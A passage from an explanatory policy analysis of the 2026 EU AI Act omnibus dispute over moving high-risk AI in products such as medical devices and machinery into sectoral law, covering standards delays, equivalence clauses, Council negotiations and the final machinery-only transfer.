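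As with machinery, the two laws apply different tests to software updates. The Medical Device Coordination Group had resolved part of this problem. If the manufacturer describes changes in advance and the inspection body approves the plan, those changes do not trigger a new assessment under either law. For other updates, the group could only point to guidelines that the Commission had not yet written.

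The shortage of inspectors is the industry's best argument. In December 2025 the EU had 51 inspection bodies for medical devices and 19 for in vitro tests. They were still working through older products that need certificates under the current laws, with final deadlines at the end of 2028 for devices and 2029 for tests. The AI Act's duties for products begin in August 2028, before either deadline. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that the switch to the current medical laws had raised certification costs by 260% and lengthened the process from 9–12 months to 12–24 months. It also quoted a warning from TEAM-NB, the inspection bodies' association, of a possible "major disruption" to the market for medical software. That warning deserves some weight because it runs against the financial interest of TEAM-NB's members, who would earn money from the AI inspections.

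But the Commission's bill might not have ended the shortage. According to the recital that explains the move, inspection bodies that assess high-risk AI in medical devices should still meet the AI-related requirements in Article 31 of the AI Act, so they would still need people who understand machine learning. The AI omnibus offered a more direct remedy by letting inspection bodies submit a single application for approval under both the AI Act and a sectoral law.

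Patient and clinical groups objected mainly to the loss of certainty. Health Action International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, urged members of Parliament in March to reject the transfer for medical devices. Its briefing, *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), argued that safeguards would depend on later Commission acts "with no guarantee as to their timing or scope", while hospitals were already using the technology. The group also complained that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful duties.

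That criticism fits the Commission's bill better than it fits the text Parliament adopted on 26 March.

Doctors and hospitals sided with the patient groups. According to DIGITALEUROPE, which was trying to rebut them, the Standing Committee of European Doctors and the hospital federation HOPE argued that the AI Act brings clarity and consistency for both manufacturers and users of AI in healthcare. The consumer organisation BEUC warned of greater risks to patients. HOPE took its position even though the Act also places duties on hospitals, which would have had less paperwork under the transfer. A hospital that buys a tumour detector has good reason to want proof of how the maker trained it, since few hospitals could check this themselves.

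DIGITALEUROPE replied that medical devices are among the most heavily regulated products in the EU and that a second set of procedures would add cost without improving safety. It was right about much of the quality system and the monitoring, but wrong about the training data and the logs.

### Where the revision stands

Negotiators left medical devices in Section A when they settled the AI omnibus in May 2026. DIGITALEUROPE complained that lawmakers had "dropped the ball" for medical technology. The Commission's separate bill could still move the devices out of Section A.

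That bill was at an early stage in the spring. In March, *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service, listed it as legislation in progress. In August, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's guide, still told manufacturers to plan for both sets of rules. The bill had apparently not become law by late 2026, and it is unclear how close Parliament and the Council are to a deal.

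EU laws took about 20 months on average to pass in the last parliamentary term, according to DIGITALEUROPE. At that pace the revision would pass in August 2027, a year before the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin, so the tumour detector might never have to meet those duties directly.

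## Would separate rules for each sector be simpler?

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain denied that the transfer would give companies much simpler rules, a benefit that might have justified weaker protection. They argued that it would break up a single set of AI requirements and "create the legal uncertainty" that its supporters wanted to remove. This prediction is fair for companies that sell the same AI to several industries, but poor for a company that makes only presses.

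### One vision module, three kinds of product

The AI Act is a "horizontal" law, which means it sets the same requirements for AI in every kind of product. Parliament's text would have put those requirements into twelve sectoral laws. The twelve sets of requirements would have matched at first, because each law referred to the same articles of the AI Act. But the Commission could then have adapted them one by one, and a correction to the rules for lifts would not have changed the rules for toys.

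Suppose a firm sells a vision module, a small camera with a model that recognises people and hands. A press maker uses it to stop the press, a lift maker to keep the doors from closing on a passenger, and a toy maker to halt a toy robot before its arm pinches a child's finger. Assume that all three uses are high-risk. (For the toy, this depends on whether toy law requires an outside check.)

The three manufacturers are the providers under the AI Act, but the module firm has the training images and test results, so it does much of the compliance work. Article 25(4) requires the firm to agree in writing with each customer what information, technical access and other help it will give. With all three products in Section A, the customers need this help to comply with the same articles. The firm can write one account of how it collected and checked its images, and one description of what the module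 logs, for all three.

The firm must still do some of the work separately for each product. Article 10 requires data that suit the setting where the system will be used. For the press, that means data covering gloved hands; for the lift, wheelchairs, prams and dogs on leads; and for the toy, very small fingers. Each product also has to go through the inspection procedure in its own sectoral law. The three governments wrote that common standards let a provider "demonstrate conformity once", which is roughly true of the firm's quality system but not of the module's accuracy.

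After the transfer, the firm would have had to follow the AI rules in machinery, lift and toy law. Because the lift law is a directive, its AI rules could also have differed between countries. If the Commission had later described representative data differently for lifts and toys, the firm would have needed two versions of its documentation, and perhaps two datasets.

The transfer would have affected the press maker and the module firm differently:

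| Company | Laws that apply before the transfer | Laws that apply after it | Sets of AI requirements before | Sets of AI requirements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press maker | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Module firm, through its three customers | 4 | 3 | 1 | Up to 3 |

The press maker would clearly have gained, since it would no longer have had to compare definitions in two laws. The module firm would also have had one fewer law to read, but it might have had to satisfy three sets of AI requirements instead of one. The added cost would have depended on how much the three sets came to differ.

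Most companies that make finished products probably resemble the press maker more than the module firm, though neither the three governments nor DIGITALEUROPE gave a count. Companies that supply AI components are more likely to sell across sectors, and they would pass at least some of their extra costs on to manufacturers. Even a manufacturer in one industry may have to follow several of the twelve laws. A press that connects to the factory's network by Wi-Fi, for example, can fall under the radio equipment directive as well as machinery law.

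A little evidence suggests that companies value common rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (October 2025), a policy brief that draws on companies' accounts of the AI Act, reports that they think a unified European framework helps set common standards "across sectors and member states". But the brief predates Parliament's vote by five months. Also, a company could like having one European law on AI and still want its own products to follow a different one.

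### Would the authorities have changed?

According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission objected that sectoral rules would lead to inconsistent standards and weaken the AI Office's oversight across sectors. DIGITALEUROPE replied that the AI Office mainly supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and that many national authorities already enforce the rules on AI in products.

The reply is correct. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the separate authorities that check lifts and toys normally also check the AI in them, so they could disagree about the module even without a transfer. But they would be interpreting the same text, and a court ruling on what counts as representative data in a lift would also guide the toy authority. With twelve separate texts, a ruling on one might not settle the meaning of the others.

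DIGITALEUROPE also relied on Parliament's limit on the Commission's power to adapt sectoral laws. But that limit only ruled out rules stricter than the AI Act's, so one sector could still have ended up with looser rules than another.

Common rules have a clearer advantage for inspection bodies. Under the European Union's amending law of July 2026, a body that inspects products under several Section A laws applies only once for authorisation under the AI Act, and the authorisation counts for all of those laws. The law also lists codes for the kinds of AI a body may inspect. One code covers systems that process images and video, whatever product they are in, so a body that has learned to test the vision module in lifts can use the same expertise for toys. The testing industry had warned that the transfer would scatter such expertise, and it was right that a full transfer would have made a common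 authorisation less useful.

### The standards that were already late

The AI Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Technical standards are supposed to tell companies what these requirements mean in practice. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write them for the EU. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is preparing a set of standards that covers every sector.

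A standard goes through several stages before it is of full legal use:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. The committee writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on it in a public enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC revise the draft and publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

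Only the last step gives companies a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that they comply, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

The presumption normally applies only to the law for which the Commission published the reference. If lawmakers moved the AI requirements for lifts into lift law, an AI Act standard would not automatically count there. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain concluded that such transfers would mean starting again "from scratch" in each sector, with a new mandate and timetable. They found this ironic, because late standards were one of the reasons for the Omnibus. The recitals of the July law confirm that reason. They list delayed standards among the factors that made compliance more burdensome than expected, and cite the same delay to justify the later deadlines.

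The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, but key ones were still unfinished in October 2025. That month the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an "exceptional package" of measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards when the committee met in Copenhagen that November, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's account in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

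#### prEN 18286

The three governments gave the example of prEN 18286, the draft European standard on quality management. It sets out how a company should organise its design, testing and record-keeping to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act. They described it as "already in public enquiry". The enquiry had run from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so it ended at least seven weeks before they finished their paper. They may have reused an older text. The mistake made their case look weaker, because the standard was further along than they claimed.

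CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It was the first AI Act standard to be referenced there. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) stresses that it is "not specific to any sector". The module firm could therefore use it to organise its work for all three customers.

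Other standards were well behind. The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft in July 2026, according to the Slovenian edition listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the start of its enquiry to adoption, and another three months to reach the Official Journal. If the enquiry on the logging draft began around the start of July, at the same pace it would be adopted in March 2027 and referenced in the Official Journal in June. That would miss the 2026 target but still leave lift and toy makers more than a year before their duties begin in August 2028.

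#### Would the work have started from scratch?

A committee on lifts could take the general standard for checking training data for bias and add what is specific to lifts, so "from scratch" is an exaggeration. DIGITALEUROPE expected this, writing that sectoral committees, which know the products, could adapt the horizontal standards once the Commission had put the AI requirements into sectoral law.

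Lawmakers can also make one law accept another law's standards, as they did for machinery in July 2026. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers who follow the AI Act's standards are presumed to meet the corresponding AI requirements in machinery law. This took one paragraph, and lawmakers could have written the same paragraph for all twelve sectors.

The three governments also chose an awkward example in EN 18286. Parliament's text would not have carried Article 17 over into sectoral law, so most sectors would have had no new quality management duty for it to support. The standards on data, logging and cybersecurity would have been better examples, because Parliament did carry over the articles they support.

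Industry's criticism of the horizontal standards had some basis too. DIGITALEUROPE cited a November 2025 MLex report that the Commission expected many of them would not give a presumption of conformity, and that CEN and CENELEC expected gaps because of a fixed deadline. DIGITALEUROPE also said general standards would have limited use for medical devices, where terms such as "risk" have a different meaning. The Commission accepted EN 18286, so the fear was exaggerated for that standard, but it may still prove justified for others.

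But DIGITALEUROPE's proposed route would not have avoided this problem. Sectoral committees would have to wait for the horizontal standards before adapting them, and would inherit any gaps. They would also need the Commission to amend the sectoral law and request new standards before they could finish. The first AI Act standard took more than three years from the Commission's request to publication. Adapting it for lifts should be faster, but DIGITALEUROPE offered no timetable.

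A single committee also makes it easier for outsiders to take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and the trade unions sent someone to Copenhagen. Groups like these have few technical experts and would struggle to follow a dozen committees, and even one may be hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

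### When two laws share an objective

The equivalence clause that Germany proposed in February 2026 would have removed duplication while keeping products in Section A. Its advantage over the transfer is that the AI Act would still apply wherever sectoral law has no equivalent requirement.

It is hard to decide what counts as the same matter. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain objected that a clause based on "the same objectives" treats rules with the same purpose as if they had the same content. For example, lift law requires powered doors to have a device that prevents crushing. When the vision module controls the doors, the AI Act's rule on training data serves the same purpose, because a module trained on too few images of wheelchairs may close the doors on one. But lift law has no rule about those images. If the shared purpose were enough, the lift maker could skip the check on the data and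 rely on the general duty to prevent crushing.

The wording of the clause therefore decides almost everything. Four versions were on offer at different times:

| Version | When sectoral law takes the AI Act's place | Likely result for the lift module's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, February 2026 | Its provisions address the requirement "with the same objective" | The AI Act's rule might not apply |
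| VDMA, spring 2026 | It is "more specific" and covers the risk | Open to argument |
| Spain, February 2026 | It is at least as detailed | The AI Act's rule applies |
| July 2026 law | It gives equivalent or higher protection, in cases the Commission specifies | The AI Act's rule applies |

The machine builders' association VDMA modelled its clause on Article 9 of machinery law, under which more specific EU laws already take precedence. The precedent is respectable, but the test works badly here because lift law is more specific about lifts and the AI Act is more specific about AI. The VDMA's clause also depends on whether sectoral law covers the risk. Lift law covers the risk of crushing, so a lift maker could argue that the AI Act's rule on training data no longer applies, even though nothing has replaced it.

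The three governments also warned that a vague clause would encourage companies to look for "the least demanding conformity pathway". This argument is less convincing, because a lift maker can't choose to follow toy law, however vague the clause is. It could look for an inspection body that interprets equivalence generously, but companies can already do that with any vague rule.

#### Attacks on the camera

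The three governments also gave the example of adversarial attacks. A pattern printed on a coat might stop the module from recognising the wearer as a person. The AI Act covers such attacks, and machinery law may too, but TÜV AI.Lab found that lift law does not even mention software.

For cybersecurity, however, EU law already had an equivalence clause. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of connected products, lets a high-risk AI system that meets that law's main security requirements count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The July law repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the AI Act's requirements. It is also limited to cybersecurity, so an inspector can tell which requirements it replaces.

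This weakens the three governments' objection to "automatic equivalence presumptions", since a carefully limited one already existed. It also shows they were right to worry about wording. A manufacturer cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act to avoid the rules on training data, but a general clause about shared objectives might have allowed this.

#### A lift has no operator

Human oversight is the example that best supports industry's argument. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, in a way that suits its risks and context. In a factory, the overseer may be the press operator or a supervisor. A lift has no operator, so the overseer may be a technician who visits once a month or someone who answers the alarm in a call centre. For a toy robot, it is presumably a parent, who may well not be in the room.

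People who design and inspect lifts can decide better than a general AI committee what oversight should mean in a lift. But they can use that knowledge to apply a general rule, as the Medical Device Coordination Group did for surgical systems, without a separate rule for each sector.

An equivalence clause based on objectives would also fail here, because it could let an emergency stop replace the AI Act's safeguards against people trusting the system too much.

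The July law uses the level of protection as its test and leaves the decision to the Commission rather than to each manufacturer. When the Council adopted the law, the Commission said the mechanism would be useful for dealing with "concrete overlaps" as new sectoral rules appear (Council of the EU, 2026). This suggests that the Commission did not yet have a long list of AI Act requirements that sectoral law already met.

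### Evidence and guesswork

The opponents had good evidence that the AI standards were late, and the texts of the laws support their point about shared objectives. But they had no evidence that twelve sets of AI rules would have diverged. Parliament's articles started from the same text, and the Commission, which would have adapted all of them, had strong reasons to keep them similar. The opponents also didn't estimate what any differences would have cost a company like the module firm.

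Industry could point to definitions that differ between laws and a shortage of authorised inspectors, both real problems for the press maker. But its claim that sectoral standards would be clearer and cheaper was also a prediction, and its cost estimates do not separate the cost of duplication from other costs.

The VDMA, one of the transfer's keenest supporters, complained of "complicated new provisions" as the compromise texts grew longer. It recommended keeping the original rules if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification. It still wanted machinery in Section B, and its warning was partly a negotiating tactic, but it shared the opponents' concern that a reform meant to simplify the law could leave companies more confused.

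Machinery will be the first test of the fragmentation argument. It now follows the sectoral route while lifts and toys remain under the AI Act, so the vision module firm has to prepare for two sets of AI requirements by August 2028. If the two sets are nearly identical, the argument will look overstated, at least for machinery, but if they differ, the firm will be among the first to bear the extra compliance costs.

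## What did the objecting states offer instead?

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain ended their non-paper with four alternatives to the transfer, each a sentence or so long and without draft legal text. The Cypriot Presidency made a more detailed offer on 17 April 2026, when it sent the ambassadors a compromise package with draft articles and four options. One option repeats the three governments' language almost word for word, but another would still have moved machinery to Section B.

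### Four alternatives to the transfer

The most ambitious alternative was to amend the AI Act wherever someone could show that it duplicated sectoral law. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain would support only "evidence-based simplification" of "duly identified duplications", which left industry to prove that a duplication existed. They gave no example, but software updates are a good candidate. The maker of the press with the hand-detecting camera has to decide under each law separately whether an update is a substantial modification, and a short amendment could make one decision count for both.

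The three governments also wanted a "once-only" process, with a single application and assessment under both laws. They wrote that the Omnibus had already introduced it, evidently referring to a new Article 28(8). That rule lets inspection bodies submit a single application for authorisation where the sectoral law allows it, though a manufacturer would probably take "once-only" to mean one form and one inspection. The press maker already had a right to a single inspection, so it would benefit only if its usual inspector was authorised sooner.

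Parliament had deleted the rule on single applications, which would have had no purpose with Section A empty. The negotiators left the rule undecided until they could settle the transfer. The German industry position paper *Industrial AI must be viewed as an opportunity, not a risk* also called for the rule's removal, although a shortage of authorised inspectors was one of industry's main complaints.

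The three governments proposed a "bridge standards mandate" for technical standards. CEN and CENELEC would work out how and when the AI Act's requirements need to complement sectoral law, and would design integrated tests. For example, an existing machinery standard might set how quickly the press must stop once a sensor detects a hand. A bridge standard could add tests of the camera with gloves, poor light and an oily lens, so that one series of tests served both laws.

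This is a practical idea, but the AI Act itself sets out when it applies, and a standard can only give manufacturers a recognised way to comply. The proposal would also have given more work to standards bodies that were already late, even though the three governments had warned that the transfer would multiply delays.

Last, the states proposed that the Commission, its AI Office and the sectoral authorities publish joint guidelines with "unified documentation". The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board had already done something similar for medical devices. Guidelines for machinery could include a template for the single technical file that the AI Act allows, with a place for the press maker to describe its training images. The guidelines would not bind a court, and an inspector could still ask for more information.

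Most of these proposals would have helped manufacturers understand and combine their duties without removing any. Only the targeted amendments could have removed a duty, and the three governments did not say which one.

### The Presidency's package of 17 April

The Presidency set out its package of five changes in Council document 8260/26, where it also told the ambassadors that the Council would not support the full transfer. The note was restricted, but Table.Media published a copy, and the Austrian parliament's register lists it under the same title and date. The Presidency wrote that it had drawn on "the suggestions of some delegations", which it did not name, and that the changes should address most of Parliament's concerns.

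#### Limiting individual requirements

A new Article 2(13) would have let the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for particular high-risk systems. It could do so only if a Section A law gave equivalent or higher protection and the AI Act's overall level of protection did not fall. The Commission would define each case in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts after a committee of national officials votes on the draft.

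For the press camera, the Commission is most likely to find overlap in logging. Where machinery law already requires a year's record of safety decisions, the Commission might conclude that the AI Act's logging rule adds too little to justify a separate duty, but it could not conclude this about the Act's rules on training data.

The Presidency's draft would have let the Commission relax only Articles 9 to 15, leaving the duties on quality management, monitoring and incident reporting in place. Parliament's approach was nearly the reverse, keeping those articles and dropping those duties. Because Article 17 covers quality management, the Presidency's mechanism could not have met Germany's February request to treat machinery law's own quality assurance procedure as satisfying most of that article.

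The Presidency wrote that its approach would "achieve the same result" as the transfer with less disruption. That is true only for requirements that overlap, and only once the Commission has acted. The draft allowed the Commission to act but did not require it to or set a deadline, so the press maker could not have counted on any relief by August 2028.

The VDMA was surprised that the Presidency had suggested implementing acts, over which it said the Council would have "very limited stopping power". It preferred delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can veto. The complaint is formally correct but overstated, because national governments vote on draft implementing acts in committee, where a qualified majority can stop them. Parliament had more reason to object, since it has no veto over implementing acts.

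The VDMA argued more convincingly that the Presidency's draft would create bureaucracy, because every case of equivalence would need a further legal act. A general clause like the VDMA's could cover all cases at once, but manufacturers and inspectors would then have to judge equivalence themselves.

#### Guidelines by August 2027

The Council's March mandate already required the Commission to explain how companies can combine procedures under the AI Act and sectoral law. The Presidency added a deadline of 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for AI in products begin. It accepted part of industry's complaint, writing that the Act already lets companies reuse documents and merge procedures but that uncertainty about these provisions stops companies from relying on them.

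This is close to the non-paper's proposal for joint guidelines, except that the Commission would write them without the sectoral authorities as co-authors. A year should be enough for the press maker to adapt its paperwork, but not to redesign the camera if the guidelines unexpectedly require it.

#### A narrower "safety component"

The Presidency openly intended its revised definition of a safety component to "clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as ...". None of the three governments' alternatives was meant to do this.

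The Presidency kept both parts of the existing definition, safety function and dangerous failure, and added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Under a new recital, the provider determines this purpose, and systems meant only for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance have no safety function.

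On its own, this would have excluded very few systems. For example, the fuel-saving flame software from the Commission's draft guidelines would still be a safety component because of what happens when it fails. The Presidency probably overstated how many systems its definition would exclude.

The Presidency had a second draft, however, for use if Parliament wanted more. It added two paragraphs to Article 6, one of which put the list of non-safety functions into the article itself. Parliament had adopted a similar list, but only for functions "where their failure would not directly create risks to health or safety". The Presidency's draft appears to delete that condition. The definition of a safety component would still have covered components whose failure is dangerous, but an accompanying recital said the concept should exclude functions "not intended to prevent and mitigate risks". Read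 literally, the recital would exclude the flame software, even though the definition covers it.

The versions compare as follows, assuming that sectoral law requires an outside check in each case:

| Version | Press camera, if a light curtain already makes the press compliant | Fuel-saving flame software that could cause carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Arguably not high-risk | Open to argument |
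| Presidency's new definition | High-risk | High-risk |
| Presidency's definition with the Article 6 additions | High-risk | Unclear, because the recital and the definition conflict |

A recital cannot override an article, so a court would probably still treat the flame software as high-risk. But a manufacturer could cite the recital to justify not paying for compliance, and an authority might not find out until something went wrong.

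The other new paragraph would exclude interests beyond health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the use of radio spectrum, from the classification. AI that chooses a router's channel to avoid interference would therefore not become high-risk merely because radio equipment law regulates interference. This is a sensible clarification and removes no protection the AI Act was meant to give.

The VDMA proposed narrowing the definition further by leaving out risks to property and adding a condition from machinery law. Under that condition, a component counts as a safety component only if the product can work without it or with a normal component in its place. The press camera would still qualify, because the press can run without it. The AI that steers a robot arm might not qualify if the arm cannot move without it, even though a fault could injure someone.

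Narrowing the definition of a safety component can exempt AI more completely than the transfer. Parliament's text kept the main technical requirements for AI that remained high-risk, but none of the high-risk duties generally apply to AI that is no longer a safety component, and no clause restores any of them.

BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which opponents of the transfer including consumer groups, doctors, hospitals, testing bodies and academics sent on 8 April, had already objected to proposals that would weaken the Act's "scope and effectiveness". They wrote before the Presidency circulated its package, so they were not responding to its narrower definition, but their objection applies to that definition too. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the three governments' condition that any simplification preserve the AI Act's level of protection.

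#### Risks that the system does not pose

Some manufacturers feared that Article 9 would make them assess every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, however remote from their product. The Presidency proposed adding that providers need not identify risks "manifestly not posed by the intended purpose" of the system. In its recital, it gave the example of a machinery safety component with no meaningful effect on most fundamental rights.

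The press maker could then have left freedom of expression out of its file, but not discrimination, because a camera that misses dark-skinned hands more often would put dark-skinned workers at greater risk. The exception also would not have covered foreseeable misuse or problems discovered after sale. The change would have saved a few pages of paperwork with little loss of safety, though the Act already limited the assessment to known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

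#### Choosing the assessment procedure

Some companies read the classification rule to mean that a product with high-risk AI must always go to an inspector, even where sectoral law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards check their own products. The Presidency's draft of Article 43(3) said the high-risk label "does not affect the choice" of procedure.

The press maker could have used this choice only if its camera does not count as "self-evolving" under machinery law.

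The draft also appears to keep the condition that such manufacturers follow AI standards, or common specifications set by the Commission, so the choice is of little use until these exist. The VDMA supported the change and proposed letting manufacturers use "other recognised means" as well, which would have made self-certification possible sooner, but with less agreement on what a manufacturer had to test.

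### Options A to D

The Presidency expected that Parliament might find the package insufficient, so it asked the ambassadors how much further they were willing to go:

| Option | What it adds to the five changes | Effect on the press maker |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Clearer procedures, and perhaps some relief later |
| B | A mandate for standards linking the AI Act to sectoral law | Possibly one set of tests for both laws |
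| C | The additions to Article 6 | Little, because the camera is still a safety component |
| D | The additions to Article 6, and the transfer of some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation" | The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly |

Of the four options, A, C and D move progressively closer to Parliament's position. B does not fit that sequence, because it adds the opponents' own idea, which D does not include. Table.Media described all four as graduated options.

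Option B would expand the work of CEN and CENELEC to establish "how and when" the AI Act's requirements are needed to complement sectoral legislation, "with integrated testing procedures". Denmark, Slovenia and Spain used almost the same words. The Presidency probably copied them, because the three governments' heading "Bridge standards mandate", a noun phrase, appears in Option B as the puzzling instruction "to bridge standards mandate".

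This also suggests that the non-paper was written before 17 April, though the Presidency could have taken the phrase from written comments that one of the three governments later reused. An earlier date would explain why the three governments did not mention the package or object to Option D, which would have moved the sector they used as their example of what would be lost in the transfer.

Option D is surprising because the Presidency said in the same numbered point that the Council would not support moving all the sectoral laws. But moving a few is a smaller step, and the Presidency evidently thought some governments might accept it. The idea was in writing two days before Chancellor Merz promised to exempt industrial AI where possible, and it resembles the partial transfer that Germany recommended on 30 April. German comments may well have inspired it, but the Presidency did not say so.

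The Presidency supplied draft text for the Article 6 additions but not for the transfer of machinery, so Option D left open whether machinery law would take over any of the AI Act's requirements. If machinery law took over none of them, the press maker would have had fewer duties than under Parliament's text.

Including Option D also had a tactical disadvantage. Table.Media reported the four options on 21 April, a week before the second trilogue. Once Parliament's negotiators could read that the Presidency was asking governments about moving machinery, they had little reason to settle for Option A.

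### Too little for Parliament and the machine builders

In mid-April, Parliament's negotiators had dismissed the Council's latest offer as too small a compromise. They may have been judging an earlier version, but the complaint also applies to the five changes, which would have left all twelve kinds of product in Section A. In the earlier *Co-Rapporteurs Package proposal*, Parliament's lead negotiators wanted sectoral law to "remain the primary framework" for checking these products. The Presidency was instead offering exceptions to the AI Act, at the Commission's discretion. Better guidelines could not resolve that disagreement. *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (2026), citing Reuters, attributes the failure of the 28 April talks to the demand to exempt sectors with their own safety rules.

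The lead negotiators' earlier text was also harsher than the one Parliament adopted. It moved every law in Section A and left "any remaining gaps" to sectoral legislation. It lacked the articles that later carried over the AI Act's technical requirements. The negotiators may have felt that Parliament had already made its concession and that the Council had yet to make one of similar size.

The VDMA said it would "firmly stand" by its demand to move at least machinery, and commented on the package only in case that demand failed. It also opposed the clause in Parliament's text that would have turned the AI Act's requirements into health and safety requirements under machinery law. It therefore wanted something close to a transfer that carried over none of the AI Act's requirements.

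## How was the dispute settled?

Parliament had voted to move twelve kinds of product to Section B, while the Council wanted to move none. Early on 7 May 2026, they agreed to move only machinery. Under the agreement, the Commission must also write the AI Act's main requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so machine builders got much less relief than they had asked for.

### The talks of 28 April and 6 May

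The member states' ambassadors met on 22 April to discuss the Presidency's package and its four options. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) has one line on the item, which says that the committee "prepared the forthcoming trilogue" and lists no national positions. Table.Media reported a day later that the Council was deliberately heading for an open conflict with Parliament. The ambassadors had evidently rejected Option D, which would have moved machinery, but their governments accepted a very similar option two weeks later.

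The trilogue on 28 April was the last one scheduled. By then the institutions agreed on the new dates for high-risk AI but were divided over AI in products, according to *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the talks broke down at around 2 am. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared for the Act faced chaos. Table.Media reported that Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise. The two sides had also not settled the details of a ban on apps that make fake nude images, but a European source told Agence Europe a week later that they were "not that far apart" on such points.

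At the ministers' meeting in Cyprus two days after the breakdown, Germany publicly asked to move only "industrial regulation", and Spain's minister said, "We do not want to go back on the AI Act." These positions were easier to reconcile than those of Parliament and the Council. Moving machinery alone would give Germany most of what it wanted and leave the Act in place for eleven other kinds of product.

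The ambassadors met again on 6 May, a few hours before the third trilogue. The Presidency could not concede on machinery without the ambassadors' support, so they probably gave it that day at the latest. It is unclear which governments changed their minds, or whether France or Poland played any part. Either country could have given the ten states a blocking minority. The negotiators emerged with a deal at 4:39 the next morning, according to Table.Media.

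Much of the haste was due to the Annex III duties, which were set to start on 2 August. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. If the negotiators had needed another two or three weeks, they might well have missed it.

But the deadline put pressure on both sides, so it does not explain why they settled on machinery. In a recital to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lawmakers refer to "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", without saying what is specific about it. They could have given a better reason, which is that machinery law was the only one of the twelve that already had rules on AI. Machinery was also the sector German industry cared about most, which probably mattered more in the overnight negotiations.

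### How the ten states voted

The ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, according to a Council of the EU note. Parliament's two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

The full Parliament adopted the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. Only 23 members had abstained in March. The increase suggests that many members were unhappy with the compromise, but the totals don't show whether they thought it weakened the Act too much or too little.

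Ministers in the Council adopted the law without debate on 29 June, at a meeting on employment, social policy and health. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) list no state as voting against it or abstaining. So all seven states, including Hungary, that Agence Europe had named in May as opponents of the transfer apparently voted for a law that made this transfer for machinery.

Their silence meant more than politeness, because governments that objected to the AI law could easily have put this on record. The same minutes name the states that opposed or abstained on two other laws that day. The Netherlands voted against a law on farmers' contracts, and Denmark abstained. Austria and Hungary voted against a law on scrapped vehicles, and Slovakia abstained.

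Only Belgium and Greece attached national statements. Both supported the law but regretted that companies would get extra time to label AI-generated content. Belgium made its agreement conditional on the ban on fake intimate images. Neither country mentioned machinery. If Greece was one of the ten, it was the only one of them to make a statement.

### What the law does to machinery

In a two-line change to Annex I, lawmakers deleted the old machinery directive from Section A and added the new machinery regulation to Section B. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machines: the classification rule, a new article on testing, and some final provisions.

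Article 6(1) still applies to AI covered by machinery law, so the press maker's hand-detecting camera is still a high-risk system. This classification now determines which machines the Commission's new rules will cover. Table.Media misread the result when it reported that AI covered by machinery law would no longer automatically be high-risk.

The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the machinery regulation. These must reflect the "relevant requirements" of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

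This differs both from the usual Section B arrangement and from what Parliament wanted in March:

| | Cars, aircraft and other older Section B products | Parliament's text, March 2026 | Machinery under the July law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, oversight, accuracy and the rest of Articles 8 to 15 | The Commission takes them into account when it writes rules | Become part of sectoral law without further action | The Commission must add them |
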